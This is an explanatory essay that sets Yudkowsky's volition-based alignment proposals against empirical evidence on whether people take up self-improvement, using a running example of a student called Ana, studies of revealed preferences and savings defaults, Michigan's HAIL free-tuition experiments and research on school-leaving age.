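# Do People Choose Self-Improvement When Offered It? The Evidence and What It Means for AI Designed to Fulfil Human Wishes

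## What does volition-based alignment promise, and what does it assume about people?

Volition-based alignment is the idea that an artificial intelligence (AI) should get its goals from what people want. Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and researchers disagree about where those goals should come from. A designer could write a moral code into the machine. A volition-based AI would instead carry out people's requests, act on the wishes they hold after careful thought, or predict what they would want if they understood their situation better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), developed two detailed versions in the early 2000s.

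Volition-based designs spare programmers from deciding what a good life is for everyone else. They also come with the hope that people who can have anything they ask for will use some of that power to learn more, become more capable and improve their characters. This is a factual claim, and there is evidence about it, from free university courses to how students use AI today.

Suppose Ana says she wants to learn statistics, but she pastes her homework into an AI system and asks for the finished answers. Her course permits such help, so she is not cheating. The AI could just as easily explain the method and check her attempts, but she has not asked for that.

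Ana's remark about learning is a stated preference, meaning one that someone reports when asked. Her request suggests a revealed preference, which an observer infers from what someone chooses. In her case the two conflict. The learning she says she wants is a form of self-improvement, meaning a lasting gain in knowledge, abilities or character that the person would count as a gain. Learning statistics qualifies for Ana because she values it, but it wouldn't for a classmate who thinks the subject is a waste of a year.

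### Friendliness as doing what people ask

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to describe an AI that would remain benevolent after it had become far more intelligent than any human. Most of the document is about how to build a mind that wants to stay friendly and can correct its own moral errors. His working model of friendly behaviour, called volition-based Friendliness, has two parts. The negative part is to avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, and to do something about them where the AI finds them. The positive part is to try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings.

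One of his short summaries of the aim included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". The word "involuntary" excludes pain that someone accepts and ignorance that someone prefers to keep. He thought individual volition might be the only thing that ultimately mattered, in which case death would be wrong only because somebody did not want to die.

Volition-based alignment therefore leaves each individual to decide what is good. Yudkowsky thought this simplified many moral disputes, since nobody has to settle whether life is better than death if each being may choose. He added that plenty of moral questions would remain open to argument, and that a fully friendly AI would have to be able to argue them, but he expected most answers to depend on individual choice.

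He pictured the extreme case as a "Sysop", a superintelligent AI that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. Nobody could kill, injure or alter another person without explicit permission, because the Sysop would not carry out the operation. Within those limits people could do as they liked. They could ask the Sysop to raise their own minds to superintelligence, but could not force that upgrade on anyone else.

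Yudkowsky expected people to choose self-improvement when offered it. He thought that respect for individual wills, combined with a superintelligence's technology, would bring "endless growth for every human being" in mind, intelligence and strength of personality. He contrasted this with mere freedom from pain and with an endless round of physical pleasures, which he called sterile. He presented this as a sample of a better future and supported it with the historical argument that nothing had stopped humanity from getting from hunting and gathering to the Internet, although people had protested at almost every step. That is a fair point about societies over thousands of years, but weak evidence about what an individual freely chooses day to day.

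He did allow for people who would decline. He called them "pedestrians", a borrowed term for people who stay within human limits and twentieth-century technology when they have other choices. In his scenario, everyone alive may upload (move their mind onto a computer) and take a six-billionth share of the solar system. They may also stay on Earth, either for good or while they think about it. Earth is a tiny fraction of the solar system's mass, so he thought it fair to leave the planet to the pedestrians if at least that fraction of humanity chose to stay. They would keep all their rights. He also likened them to people who walk through rain and heat while sensible people take an air-conditioned car, which suggests that he did not expect many.

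Ana wants to grow but tonight asks for something else, unlike a pedestrian, who has considered growth and turned it down. Yudkowsky discussed a similar case when commenting on Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which nobody may intervene in a citizen's mind without consent. A citizen who goes mad may suffer for ages because the damaged mind can no longer authorise help. Yudkowsky interrupted his quotation of the passage to ask whether these people hadn't seen this coming and hadn't given permission in advance. In the same discussion he imagined an AI that helps people "be all they can be, or all they choose to be". The forecast of endless growth depends on what people can be and what they choose to be being much the same.

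In the document's questions and answers, Yudkowsky informally described a friendly AI as one that "does what you ask, as long as it doesn't hurt anyone else". This request-fulfilling design is the simplest kind of volition-based alignment, but he called it an interim result. The AI would start by fulfilling requests so that it behaved well while it worked towards a final account of friendliness. That account would rest on the mental machinery that all humans share and from which they produce their different moral philosophies. He left open that it might come back to volition.

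A request-fulfilling AI does Ana's homework because she asked and nobody else is worse off. It would have taught her just as readily if she had asked for a lesson.

### From decision to volition

Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) distinguished what people ask for from what they want. He began with two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's *decision* is to take box A, while his *volition* (what he would still want after his mistakes were corrected) is for box B.

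Yudkowsky gave four accounts of why handing over box A fails to help:

- Fred will be disappointed when he opens it, and would have been happier with box B.
- He would look back on choosing A with regret, and on choosing B with satisfaction.
- He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and "box A" was only his guess at which box that was.
- If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B.

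All four agree in Fred's case but not in Ana's. She may feel only relief when the answers appear, and may not regret copying them until an exam weeks later. It is unclear whether she wanted finished homework or a knowledge of statistics. She may also not be missing any facts, since she may already know that copying answers will teach her little.

Yudkowsky also listed ways to help Fred: advise him, let him look inside, hand him box B, burn box A, quietly move the diamond, or let him make his own mistake so that he takes more care with boxes in future. Only the last aims to improve Fred himself, and it does so by withholding the diamond.

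A more everyday example comes from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a wiki article edited by Yudkowsky and others and last revised in 2023. A friend asks you for orange juice, but the refrigerator has only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would have asked for it if they had seen inside. The article treats the whole theory as a set of caveats to the naive idea that helping people means giving them whatever they ask for.

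To find a person's volition, an AI must start from knowledge about them, perhaps a complete readout of the brain, and work out what a changed version of them would choose. In a mailing-list post that June, *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, Yudkowsky (2004) stressed that the AI should work out what extrapolated people would *decide*. He considered this a more general question than what they would want, because humans do not act on a single consistent scale of wants. He pointed out that wants are also deduced from decisions in the original mathematics of expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice. On this account the AI still infers wants from choices, as someone studying revealed preference does, but the choices are those of an imagined Ana with more knowledge and better judgement than the real one.

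### The clauses of coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this procedure to humanity as a whole. The AI would act on what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", subject to further conditions about social life and agreement.

The clause "knew more" covers Fred and his boxes. It also covers Ana if she believes that reading a worked solution teaches as much as finding one herself, because she may ask for something else once she learns that it doesn't.

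"Thought faster" covers cases where a person would change their plan if they had more time to think. Yudkowsky imagined someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week of thinking would prefer a simple method with three ropes and a teddy bear. He extended the clause to include thinking better as well as faster. If Ana could do a week's thinking in the moment before she sends her request, she might remember that she has to sit the examination herself.

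Suppose, though, that Ana has all the facts and has thought it through. She is tired, the exercises are dull, and the easy way tempts her more than she would like. Neither more information nor more thought would change her request. The outcome then depends on the clause "were more the people we wished we were", which Yudkowsky explained using the example of a murder.

In an example from Yudkowsky, Fred has decided to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and that his talk of protecting others is rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to grow one day into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. When the AI projects Fred's development, his wish to be free of hatred deepens over the years, even after he learns that celestial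 beings are a myth. A less hateful Fred would reject the plan and be horrified by his earlier self. Yudkowsky concluded that the killing is Fred's decision but not part of his volition.

The reasoning rests on second-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. People want things they do not want to want, and Yudkowsky held that everyone has some part of themselves they would change if they could. He reserved the word "humane" for what human beings, being human, wish they were. He suspected that if people could routinely edit their own minds, they would think of Fred's regret after the edit much as they think of his regret after opening the wrong box.

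The same inquiry can lead to either answer for Ana, because nothing in the clause guarantees that the more strenuous wish prevails. The AI would ask whether her wish to learn statistics would last and deepen as she matured, and whether she would disown tonight's request if she were less tired. If both are true, learning is her volition. But perhaps she talks about statistics because her parents admire it, and would lose the ambition once she understood this. In that case, the finished homework may be closer to what she wants.

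In Arbital's version of the condition, people know themselves perfectly and have better self-control, or a better ability to modify themselves. This fits Ana more closely than a story about hatred does, since poor self-control is a natural description of failing to follow a plan one evening because of present bias, the extra weight people give to costs that arrive now. But the 2004 clause lets the person choose the direction of change, and they might wish to be less disciplined and more easygoing, whereas better self-control favours plans over impulses from the start. The article concedes that this raises the question of which parts of a self should govern the others. Philosophers have objections to idealised wants in either form.

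The remaining clauses deal with people in groups and with the procedure itself. "Had grown up farther together" means the AI should model people as they influence one another, because making every decision in isolation would not make anyone a better version of themselves. People may also judge some influences not worth modelling, such as Yudkowsky's example of the most appealing trash television. The AI should leave options open where extrapolated wishes diverge. When they conflict, it weighs strength and clarity as well as numbers, so a firm wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a mild and confused preference of 60 per cent. The last two clauses let people's wishes determine which of their desires enter the calculation, and allow the procedure to be rewritten or replaced by its own output.

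"Coherent" thus restricts what the AI may do. Yudkowsky explained, in a remark reproduced on the wiki of the discussion forum LessWrong, that the AI should act only on the parts of an extrapolated volition that cohere. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would agree that they do not want an AI to turn them into paperclips, but nobody expects agreement on pizza toppings. Wanting to learn statistics is like a preference for toppings, in that nobody expects everyone to share it. A more general wish, such as wanting help in keeping to one's own plans, might cohere, but this is an open question.

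### Spread, muddle and distance

An extrapolation can be more or less trustworthy, and Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of this.

*Spread* is unpredictability. You may have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can calculate today. Ana's volition has wide spread if a good teacher next month would make her a statistician and a bad one would put her off statistics for life. The wish to be a better person can widen the spread, because someone unsure what kind of person to become is unsure about a thousand smaller things. The same wish can also narrow the spread. For example, a person torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

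*Muddle* is self-contradiction in a person's volition, as when someone would complain loudly if denied a banana but would not want it after getting it. Ana may be muddled about her homework, since she is sorry to have learned nothing if the AI does it for her and annoyed at the delay if it insists on teaching her.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as they are now, and how shaky the steps that led to it are. The person's actual decision is "ground zero". A short-distance volition is one the person would readily accept once it was explained. A medium-distance volition would seem obvious to them, but only after long education and argument. A long-distance volition would be incomprehensible to the present person. Yudkowsky placed Fred's rejection of murder at medium distance. Ana's wish to learn is much nearer, since she has already voiced it.

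Yudkowsky thought that as distance and spread grow, the AI should lose confidence in "do this" much faster than in "don't do that". For example, our remote future selves might have an 80 per cent chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow. That would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake. Later in the same document, he took these rules out of the core of the proposal and treated them as optional features of a world people might enjoy living in. He also imagined that CEV would set a few background rules and give humanity something like emergency first aid, without managing individual lives. So a CEV-based AI would not necessarily make Ana do the exercises, even if her volition plainly favours learning.

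### The argument, and the premise that needs evidence

The hope of 2001 can be set out as an argument, although Yudkowsky did not number its steps:

1. A sufficiently advanced AI can do almost anything that a person asks.
2. It does what each person asks as long as no one else is harmed, and it forces nothing on anyone.
3. Improvement is among the things people can ask for.
4. People who are free to improve will mostly do so. **(This is the empirical premise.)**
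5. A future in which most people keep improving is a good one.
6. Therefore an AI that does what people ask will bring about a good future.

Premise 4 is about people, and we can already gather evidence on it. Premises 1 to 3 describe the machine, and premise 5 is a value judgement. The word "mostly" in premise 4 is a concession, since Yudkowsky wrote of growth for every human being and then allowed for pedestrians. The premise covers continuing as well as starting, because a population that signs up for improvement and gives it up within a fortnight does not enjoy endless growth.

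Request-fulfilling designs depend on premise 4 being true of people's actual choices, because those choices are all the AI has to act on. If most people choose as Ana does tonight, most people will get finished homework. Nobody would have been coerced, and by the standard that leaves "what is good?" to individuals, nothing need have gone wrong. But people would not get the promised growth, and Ana would not get whatever she meant when she said she wanted to learn.

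A defender of the 2001 picture could reply that Ana balks at effort, and that a Sysop could simply give her the knowledge. If improvement took no effort, evidence from demanding courses would understate how much of it people would choose. This has some force, so it is important to ask whether people want to be different even when the change is easy. The reply does not apply, however, to designs that must work before such upgrades exist.

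CEV needs only a weaker form of premise 4, a claim about what people wish. Ana can ask for finished answers every evening and learning can still be her volition, provided that the Ana she wishes to be would choose it. But Yudkowsky had little evidence for the weaker claim either. He asked what would happen if only a few people wished to be better strongly enough for the extrapolation to disregard their nastiness. He thought it unlikely that most of humanity lacked such a wish, but called his grounds "worthless reasoning" because they were pure intuition. He said the wish looked universal across cultures, but that history books seldom record interviews with ordinary people. He was also writing about moral improvement, and the wish to be kinder may be more or less common than the wish to know statistics.

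A CEV-based AI can begin its work among people who only wish to improve, but it can't hand over control until they have actually improved. Yudkowsky described CEV as a breathing space in which humanity could grow up. People's immediate decisions would count for something from the beginning. As people became wiser and better informed, their decisions would come to match their volitions, until they could govern themselves by direct vote.

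Premise 4 can be read as a claim about what people choose or about what they wish for, and the two readings need different evidence. Someone turning down a free course is direct evidence against the claim about choices. It is much weaker evidence about that person's wishes, because people decline things they want for many reasons, such as lack of time, lack of money, or doubt that the course is any good.

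## What does it show when someone turns down a chance to improve?

Suppose Ana says she wants to learn statistics but doesn't sign up when her university offers a free evening course. She may prefer to keep her evenings free, despite what she says, or she may have meant to sign up and forgotten. Most evidence on whether people choose self-improvement consists of counts of how many people accepted an offer, so its value depends on which explanation is usually right.

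### Inferring preferences from choices

The first observer follows an idea from the American economist Paul Samuelson. Earlier economists had explained choices by the pleasure, or utility, that people expected from them, which nobody could measure. In 1938 Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices and leaving mental states out of the theory, according to the entry *Preferences* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2006). If a person takes x when she could have had y, she has revealed a preference for x over y.

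A single choice is little evidence of what someone prefers, so the theory depends on consistency between choices. If Ana picks the course over a film, a film over a novel, and a novel over the course, her choices form a cycle that no ranking of the three options can explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with cycles using a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. She would pay ten cents for each swap, so a dealer could keep trading her the same three stamps until she ran out of money.

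Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases fits a consumer who maximises a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it has no revealed preference cycle containing a strict relation (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). A relation is strict when the person passed over something that would have cost less than what she bought.

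Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If Ana turns down a statistics course because she wrongly thinks it requires advanced algebra, she makes the same choice as a classmate who hates the subject. If she refuses every course, her choices are consistent, so an economist can still write down a utility function that ranks her free evenings above statistics.

Most economists did not follow Samuelson in dropping mental states. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable" and argues that preferences are a person's overall comparative evaluations of the options. He was replying to three critics, so the dispute continues.

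### Sen's objection

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977) criticised revealed preference theory in *Rational Fools*. He argued that there are ways to learn what people prefer besides observing their choices, such as asking them, and that a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, only one of which is the chooser's own welfare.

Sen also complained that the definitions make anyone who chooses consistently look self-interested, since even an altruist or a class-conscious militant appears to maximise their own utility. The theory uses preferences to explain the same behaviour that defines them. He granted that inconsistent choices could in principle refute it, but thought such choices were hard to identify in daily life. Someone who chooses differently on two evenings may like variety, or her tastes may have changed.

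Sen's main example of a choice that departs from welfare is commitment. Suppose Ana skips the course to look after her sister's children. If the thought of her sister struggling makes Ana miserable, she is acting from sympathy, and helping improves her own welfare. If she would feel no worse for not helping but thinks she ought to, she is acting from commitment, which he said drives "a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". Her absence would look the same on an attendance register either way, and in neither case would it show that she doesn't want to learn statistics. Commitment can also lead someone to accept an offer, as when an office worker sits through a dreary first-aid course because she thinks somebody in the building should know first aid.

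Sen suggested that people rank their own preference rankings, which is a formal way to describe second-order desires. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a blog essay on the paper, describes someone who would enjoy the lamb but orders the vegetarian dish because they wish they liked vegetarian food more. On this account, Ana might prefer a free evening but rank a more studious set of preferences above her own. Sen concluded that observed choices alone cannot show how often people act on commitments, and that researchers also need introspection and discussion.

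### When choices mislead

Sen's argument leaves open when a choice is good evidence and when it is poor. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) address this in *How are Preferences Revealed?* by distinguishing revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's true interests. They would take a ten-year-old's choice of chocolate ice cream over vanilla at face value, but they name five conditions under which the two are likely to differ. Their evidence comes mainly from saving and investing, though each condition is easy to find in learning too.

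The first is passive choice, where people accept whatever happens if they do nothing. A student who never registers for an optional tutorial has made no visible decision. At four American companies, when employees had to sign up for the retirement plan, 25 to 43 per cent had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86 to 96 per cent were in the plan. The wish to save is unlikely to have differed that much between the two groups.

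When choices are complex, people delay deciding and tend towards simpler options. An adult who opens a catalogue of several hundred online courses may close it without choosing one. Participation in retirement plans was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra investment funds offered.

Limited personal experience matters because people learn from feedback. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee cuts the chance of paying another the next month by a third. A school-leaver deciding whether to go to university usually makes that choice once, with no earlier mistakes to learn from.

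Marketing by third parties can also lead people to make choices that don't serve their interests. Investors pay widely different fees for funds that track the same share index, partly because of branding. Similarly, a learner may pay for a heavily advertised programming course when a free one would teach as much. Marketing therefore makes both accepting and refusing a chance to improve less reliable as evidence of a person's interests.

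The last condition is intertemporal choice, where effort and benefits come at different times. A man may decide in March to practise the piano every evening in May, then watch television on the first evening. Both choices reveal a preference, and present bias makes them conflict. Beshears and colleagues say that deciding which choice represents his interests requires a further assumption.

A long course often meets several of these conditions at once, so turning down a course is weaker evidence of what a person wants than turning down vanilla ice cream.

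### Five explanations for a refusal

Ana may not want to learn statistics. Or she may not know about the course, doubt that it works, face obstacles other than the fee, or be putting it off. An experimenter can tell these explanations apart by making one change for a randomly chosen half of a group and keeping everything else the same, including the price.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that supports it |
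|---|---|---|
| She does not want the improvement | What the course teaches, with the same hours and teacher | As many people sign up for an equally enjoyable course that builds no skill |
| She does not know of the offer | Who gets a personal notice | The notice raises sign-ups |
| She doubts it works | Evidence of past students' results, shown to people who already know of the course | Belief in the course rises, and sign-ups rise with it |
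| She faces other costs | Paperwork, travel or childcare, one at a time | Sign-ups rise when that cost falls |
| She is putting it off | The start date, the default or a deadline for answering | More people say yes to a course next term than to one tonight, or more join when they must answer yes or no |

Studies of retirement saving have looked at several of these changes, often at companies that changed their procedures without randomly assigning employees. At two firms, employees who had not joined the plan were given a simple way to choose one preselected contribution rate and investment mix. They kept all their other options, and participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points. The simpler form took less effort to complete, but it also gave people less reason to postpone filling it in, so reduced delay may explain part of the increase.

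Information alone did much less. A two-page survey that taught employees about their employer's matching contributions did not lead non-participants to join, even though the older ones were giving up matching money they could have withdrawn without penalty. Ignorance or doubt may still have been part of the problem, because employees may have skimmed the pages. An experimenter should therefore also check what people believe afterwards.

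Defaults are an imprecise test of procrastination. People may stay in a plan because they take the default as advice, or because leaving is a nuisance, so 90 per cent enrolment does not show that 90 per cent want to save. Requiring an answer is a better test because it removes the default. One firm told new employees to say yes or no within 30 days, and about 95 per cent answered. Enrolment was between the rates under opt-in and automatic enrolment, slightly closer to the automatic rate. The difference between being enrolled and wanting to be matters even more for education, because a student enrolled automatically still has to turn up, while a saver's money builds up even if she forgets about it.

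People can also have more than one reason for declining. If Ana both doubts the course and tends to put things off, removing only one obstacle may not change her decision, and an experimenter who tested each change separately would wrongly conclude that neither obstacle mattered. Experimenters also need to test the changes together.

### One hundred people and a free course

An invented example shows how much a single figure can hide. A college offers a free course to 100 people.

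| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the offer | 100 | |
| Hear of it | 80 | 80% |
| Want it | 40 | 50% |
| Enrol | 30 | 75% |
| Finish | 6 | 20% |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.06, so 6 per cent of the original group finish the course, although 40 per cent want it. Of the 94 people who do not finish, 20 never heard of it (perhaps because they did not read an email), 40 heard of it and did not want it, 10 wanted it but did not enrol, and 24 enrolled and stopped. Fewer than half of the 94 are therefore known not to want it.

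Even 40 per cent may be too low, since nobody knows how many of the 20 people who never heard about the course would have wanted it. If half of them would have, as among those who did hear, the true figure is 50 per cent.

The college's completion rate also depends on whom it counts. Uptake, the share of people offered something who start using it, is 30 per cent. Completion is 20 per cent among those who enrolled, but 6 per cent among everyone offered the course. Some of the 24 who stopped may have learned what they came for in three lessons, while others may have found they did not want the subject after all.

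The stages also show where help would most increase the number of people who finish. If everyone heard of the course and the other shares stayed the same, an average of 7.5 people would finish. If the college instead doubled the share of enrolled students who finish, the average would be 12.

This doesn't prove that low completion hides a widespread wish to learn. Six people would also finish if all 100 heard of the course, only six wanted it, and those six enrolled and completed it. Someone who knows only how many people heard of the course and how many finished can't tell whether six people wanted it or 40. Even if 40 did, that would support only the claim about what people wish for. With a request-fulfilling AI, the 34 who wanted the course but didn't complete it would grow no more than if they had never wanted it, unless they asked for help to continue.

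### Explaining away every refusal

Someone could use the five explanations to excuse every refusal. They could say that Ana was busy, or if she had time, that the advertising was poor, or if the advertising was good, that she was procrastinating. If we argue this way, nothing Ana does could disprove the claim that she wants to improve. Sen found the same fault in the theory that everyone is self-interested.

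Economists have a similar dispute about "true" preferences. According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, before the 1980s they generally agreed that people's preferences were consistent, unaffected by irrelevant features of the situation, and revealed by their choices. Experiments then found systematic departures from this picture. Many behavioural economists responded by trying to work out what people would prefer if they made no errors. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises this approach as psychologically and philosophically problematic because it assumes a rational agent inside each person. *Be Happy* reports a related worry that the more biases researchers find, the less sure they can be of what anyone would choose without them.

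The remedy is to say beforehand what would count as not wanting something. Beshears and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence, including choices people have to make actively, choices made after long experience, choices by people who understand the subject, and self-reports. They think self-reports deserve some weight but not blind trust. At one company, two-thirds of employees surveyed said they were saving too little, and a third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Smokers offer better evidence of a real wish, because many have tried to quit, which is harder than answering a survey. About 70 per cent of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41 per cent had stopped for at least a day in the previous year before starting again.

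So people who wish to improve should sometimes try to, even if they fail, or say yes once the obstacles are gone. Suppose a researcher returns to the 40 people who heard of the free course and did not want it. She lets them sit in on a lesson, shows them what past students learned, arranges childcare, and asks for a yes or no about a course starting next term. If 35 still say no, and a year later say they are glad they refused, she should believe that they did not want the course. If most people responded this way to most of the improvements they were offered, that would count against the claim that people wish to improve, as well as the claim that they choose to.

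## Do people take up education when it is cheap or free?

Cutting the price of a course can show whether money was keeping people away. In Michigan, a group of economists instead left the price of university almost unchanged and had the university promise free tuition earlier and more firmly. Far more students applied. That result is hard to explain if the students had already weighed the true cost of a place against its value to them.

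### A promise of money they would have received anyway

The University of Michigan's main campus, in Ann Arbor, is the most selective college in the state and the cheapest place for the state's poorest families to earn a bachelor's degree, yet many well-qualified students from poor families never applied. For a family with an income below $30,000, the yearly cost after grants was about $3,200 at Ann Arbor, $7,100 at Michigan State University and $12,300 at Eastern Michigan University (Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues, 2021, *Closing the Gap*). Ninety-one per cent of Ann Arbor students graduated within six years, compared with 41 per cent at Eastern Michigan.

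The researchers used state records to find 3,910 students in their last year of high school who had strong grades and test scores and qualified for free or reduced-price school meals. They randomly assigned whole schools, because classmates talk to one another. In half the schools, eligible students received a large, bright packet in September offering them the HAIL Scholarship. In a letter, the university's president promised them four years of free tuition and fees, worth about $60,000, if they applied and were admitted, with no financial aid forms required. Students in the other schools received the usual brochures.

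The promise cost the university very little, because it already met the full financial need of students this poor. Among students who enrolled, the two groups received almost identical aid.

| Share of all students in the group | Usual brochures | HAIL offer |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to Ann Arbor | 26% | 68% |
| Won a place | 15% | 32% |
| Enrolled | 12% | 27% |

The university had rejected most of the students who applied but did not enrol. More than 80 per cent of those admitted with the HAIL offer enrolled.

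Before the packets went out, these students had taken a college entrance test and could choose which colleges would see their scores. Burland, Delaney and colleagues (2026) followed the same students in *Degrees of Mobility* and used these choices as a sign of earlier interest in Ann Arbor. More than half of the students who enrolled because of the offer had already sent their scores there, compared with 79 per cent of those who would have enrolled anyway and 36 per cent of those who did not enroll even with the offer.

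However, of 15 HAIL students interviewed after enrolling, 12 said they had not intended to apply before the packet arrived. Both findings could be true, since a student may select a famous university on a test form in spring and drop the idea by autumn. In that case, the student did want to go, but not enough to apply without the packet.

About a third of the students who received the offer did not apply. Some probably never read it. Each packet promised a free T-shirt to the student for visiting a personal web address, and about 40 per cent logged on. Others may have preferred a college closer to home. Students who did not enroll even with the offer went to high schools 106 miles from Ann Arbor on average, compared with 64 miles for those who would have enrolled without it.

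### Better colleges, but no more students

In 2021 the researchers also reported that the HAIL offer had raised the share of students who went to any college by 3.8 percentage points, but Burland and her co-authors withdrew this finding in the follow-up. It would have been direct evidence that a firmer promise leads more people to choose education. Colleges had since corrected the attendance records they send to a national database, which changed the entries of 260 students in the experiment. On the corrected records, 90 per cent of each group went to college.

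The offer therefore changed where students went to college. Burland and colleagues found that it raised enrolment across the University of Michigan's campuses by 21 percentage points, including students who agreed to spend a year at one of the two smaller campuses first. About 17 of those points came from students who would otherwise have gone to less selective four-year colleges, and the other four from students who would have gone to community colleges, which mostly offer two-year courses.

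Only about one in fifteen of the students whom the offer had brought to Ann Arbor transferred out of the university in the second year. The offer seems to have helped students finish sooner, since the share with a bachelor's degree after four years rose by 4.1 percentage points from 39 per cent, although that estimate is imprecise. After six years, 63 per cent of each group had a degree, but about 26 per cent of the HAIL group had earned a degree from a highly selective college, against 14 per cent of the others.

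The researchers had predicted that the graduation rate would rise by about seven percentage points, but they had underestimated how determined these students already were. Without the offer, 77 per cent of the students who changed their plans would have graduated within six years, at colleges where only 52 per cent of low-income students usually do.

Whether this amounts to more self-improvement depends on what a better college adds. Burland and colleagues estimate, from what each college's past students earn, that attending the university raises a student's later earnings by 18 to 25 per cent. The university's students also have stronger classmates, and it spends nearly twice as much on teaching each of them, but none of this measures how much more they learned.

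A lower price can also draw people to a worse choice. Burland and colleagues describe a study by Cohodes and Goodman (2014) of high-achieving students in Massachusetts, where the best colleges are private. A small tuition discount attracted some of them to public colleges with fewer resources. Their chance of graduating fell by 2.5 percentage points, a harm that would not show up in a count of how many students accepted the discount.

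### Knowing about free tuition and being sure of it

The HAIL packet told students about free tuition and also guaranteed it, so the first experiment could not show which mattered more. In 2017 the university began advertising a second scheme, the Go Blue Guarantee, on billboards and television. It promised free tuition to families in the state with an income below $65,000 and assets below $50,000. But students found out whether they qualified only after they had applied, filled in the aid forms and been admitted.

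*The Power of Certainty* (Burland, Dynarski and colleagues, 2023) compared the two schemes in a new experiment with 1,796 students at 477 schools. One group received the HAIL promise, another received a similar packet describing the Go Blue Guarantee, and a control group received ordinary recruitment material. The president's letters to the first two groups differed in only one paragraph.

In the control group, 35 per cent of students applied. Information about free tuition raised this by 8 percentage points, and the HAIL promise raised it by 28. The promise also increased enrolment from 17 to 26 per cent. The researchers detected no effect of information on enrolment, but with about 600 students in each group they could have missed a small one.

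Most of the students who heard about the Go Blue Guarantee would have qualified for it. Around 90 per cent of students this poor receive grants covering their full tuition at Michigan. But a 17-year-old may not know what her parents own, and may not believe an advertisement with conditions attached, so the offer can still seem to carry the risk of a large bill.

The promise removed several obstacles at once. Students no longer had to wonder about the price, fill in forms to find it out, or reapply for the money every year. The forms alone can't have been an absolute barrier, because 99 per cent of HAIL students who enrolled at Ann Arbor in the first experiment eventually completed them, with reminders from staff. By then, the forms could only bring them extra money.

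For other families, the forms themselves do seem to matter. Bettinger, Long and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment at offices of the American tax-preparation firm H&R Block. Staff had just completed the families' tax returns, so they could use the same figures to fill in most of the federal application for student aid. Another group of families learned only how much aid they might get. Dynarski and colleagues report that help with the form raised the share of students who completed two years of college by 8 percentage points, while information alone had no effect.

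This is better evidence than HAIL that removing an obstacle can lead people to get more education, because it measures years completed and not only the choice of college. It doesn't tell us whether the form was too difficult or families had been putting it off, because sitting down with a tax adviser both gives them help with the hard questions and keeps them from delaying.

### Students who had to stay

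When a government raises the school-leaving age, some teenagers who would have left must stay another year. Economists can compare them with slightly older people who were free to leave. If those who had to stay do much better in later life, those who left may have made a mistake.

*Do dropouts drop out too soon?* (Oreopoulos, 2007) used compulsory schooling laws and found that an extra compulsory year raised lifetime wealth by about 15 per cent. People who had to stay in school were also less likely to report being unemployed, unhappy or in poor health.

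A student who compares her options fairly and still leaves school must dislike the idea of another year there enough to give up the future income it would bring. Oreopoulos concluded that aversion to school alone is unlikely to explain why people forgo so much income. They may also underestimate what school is worth, need a wage immediately, or give too little weight to the future.

Giving little weight to the future can be reasonable. Suppose another year at school would raise a student's pay by $1,500 a year for 40 years. That extra pay is worth about $34,700 to her today if she discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, but about $7,500 if she discounts it at 20 per cent, in which case she might reasonably prefer to leave. Present bias is different because it makes her go against her own plans, as when she decides in the summer to stay on and then leaves in November. The leaving-age studies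 record when people left but not what they had planned.

Other economists dispute the size of the gains. In an earlier study of Britain's 1947 reform, Oreopoulos found that an extra year of school raised earnings by about 15 per cent. *Forced to be rich?*, a reanalysis of the same survey, puts the figure at about 3 per cent on average, 4 to 7 per cent for men, and finds no sign of a gain for women. A second set of earnings records, which the reanalysis treats as more reliable, showed a gain of 3 to 4 per cent for men and no gain for women.

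Whether leaving school was sensible depends heavily on which side of the disagreement is right. Suppose a girl can leave now and work 40 years at steady pay, or stay one more year and work 39 years at a higher rate. The table gives her total earnings as multiples of a year's pay at the lower rate, without adjusting for her preference for having money sooner.

| Rise in pay from the extra year | Total if she leaves | Total if she stays | Gain from staying |
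|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 40 | 44.9 | 4.9 |
| 7% | 40 | 41.7 | 1.7 |
| 3% | 40 | 40.2 | 0.2 |
| 0% | 40 | 39.0 | −1.0 |

She would have to hate school to leave at 15 per cent, because she would give up nearly five years' pay, but at 3 per cent she would lose almost nothing, so a mild dislike of school would be reason enough.

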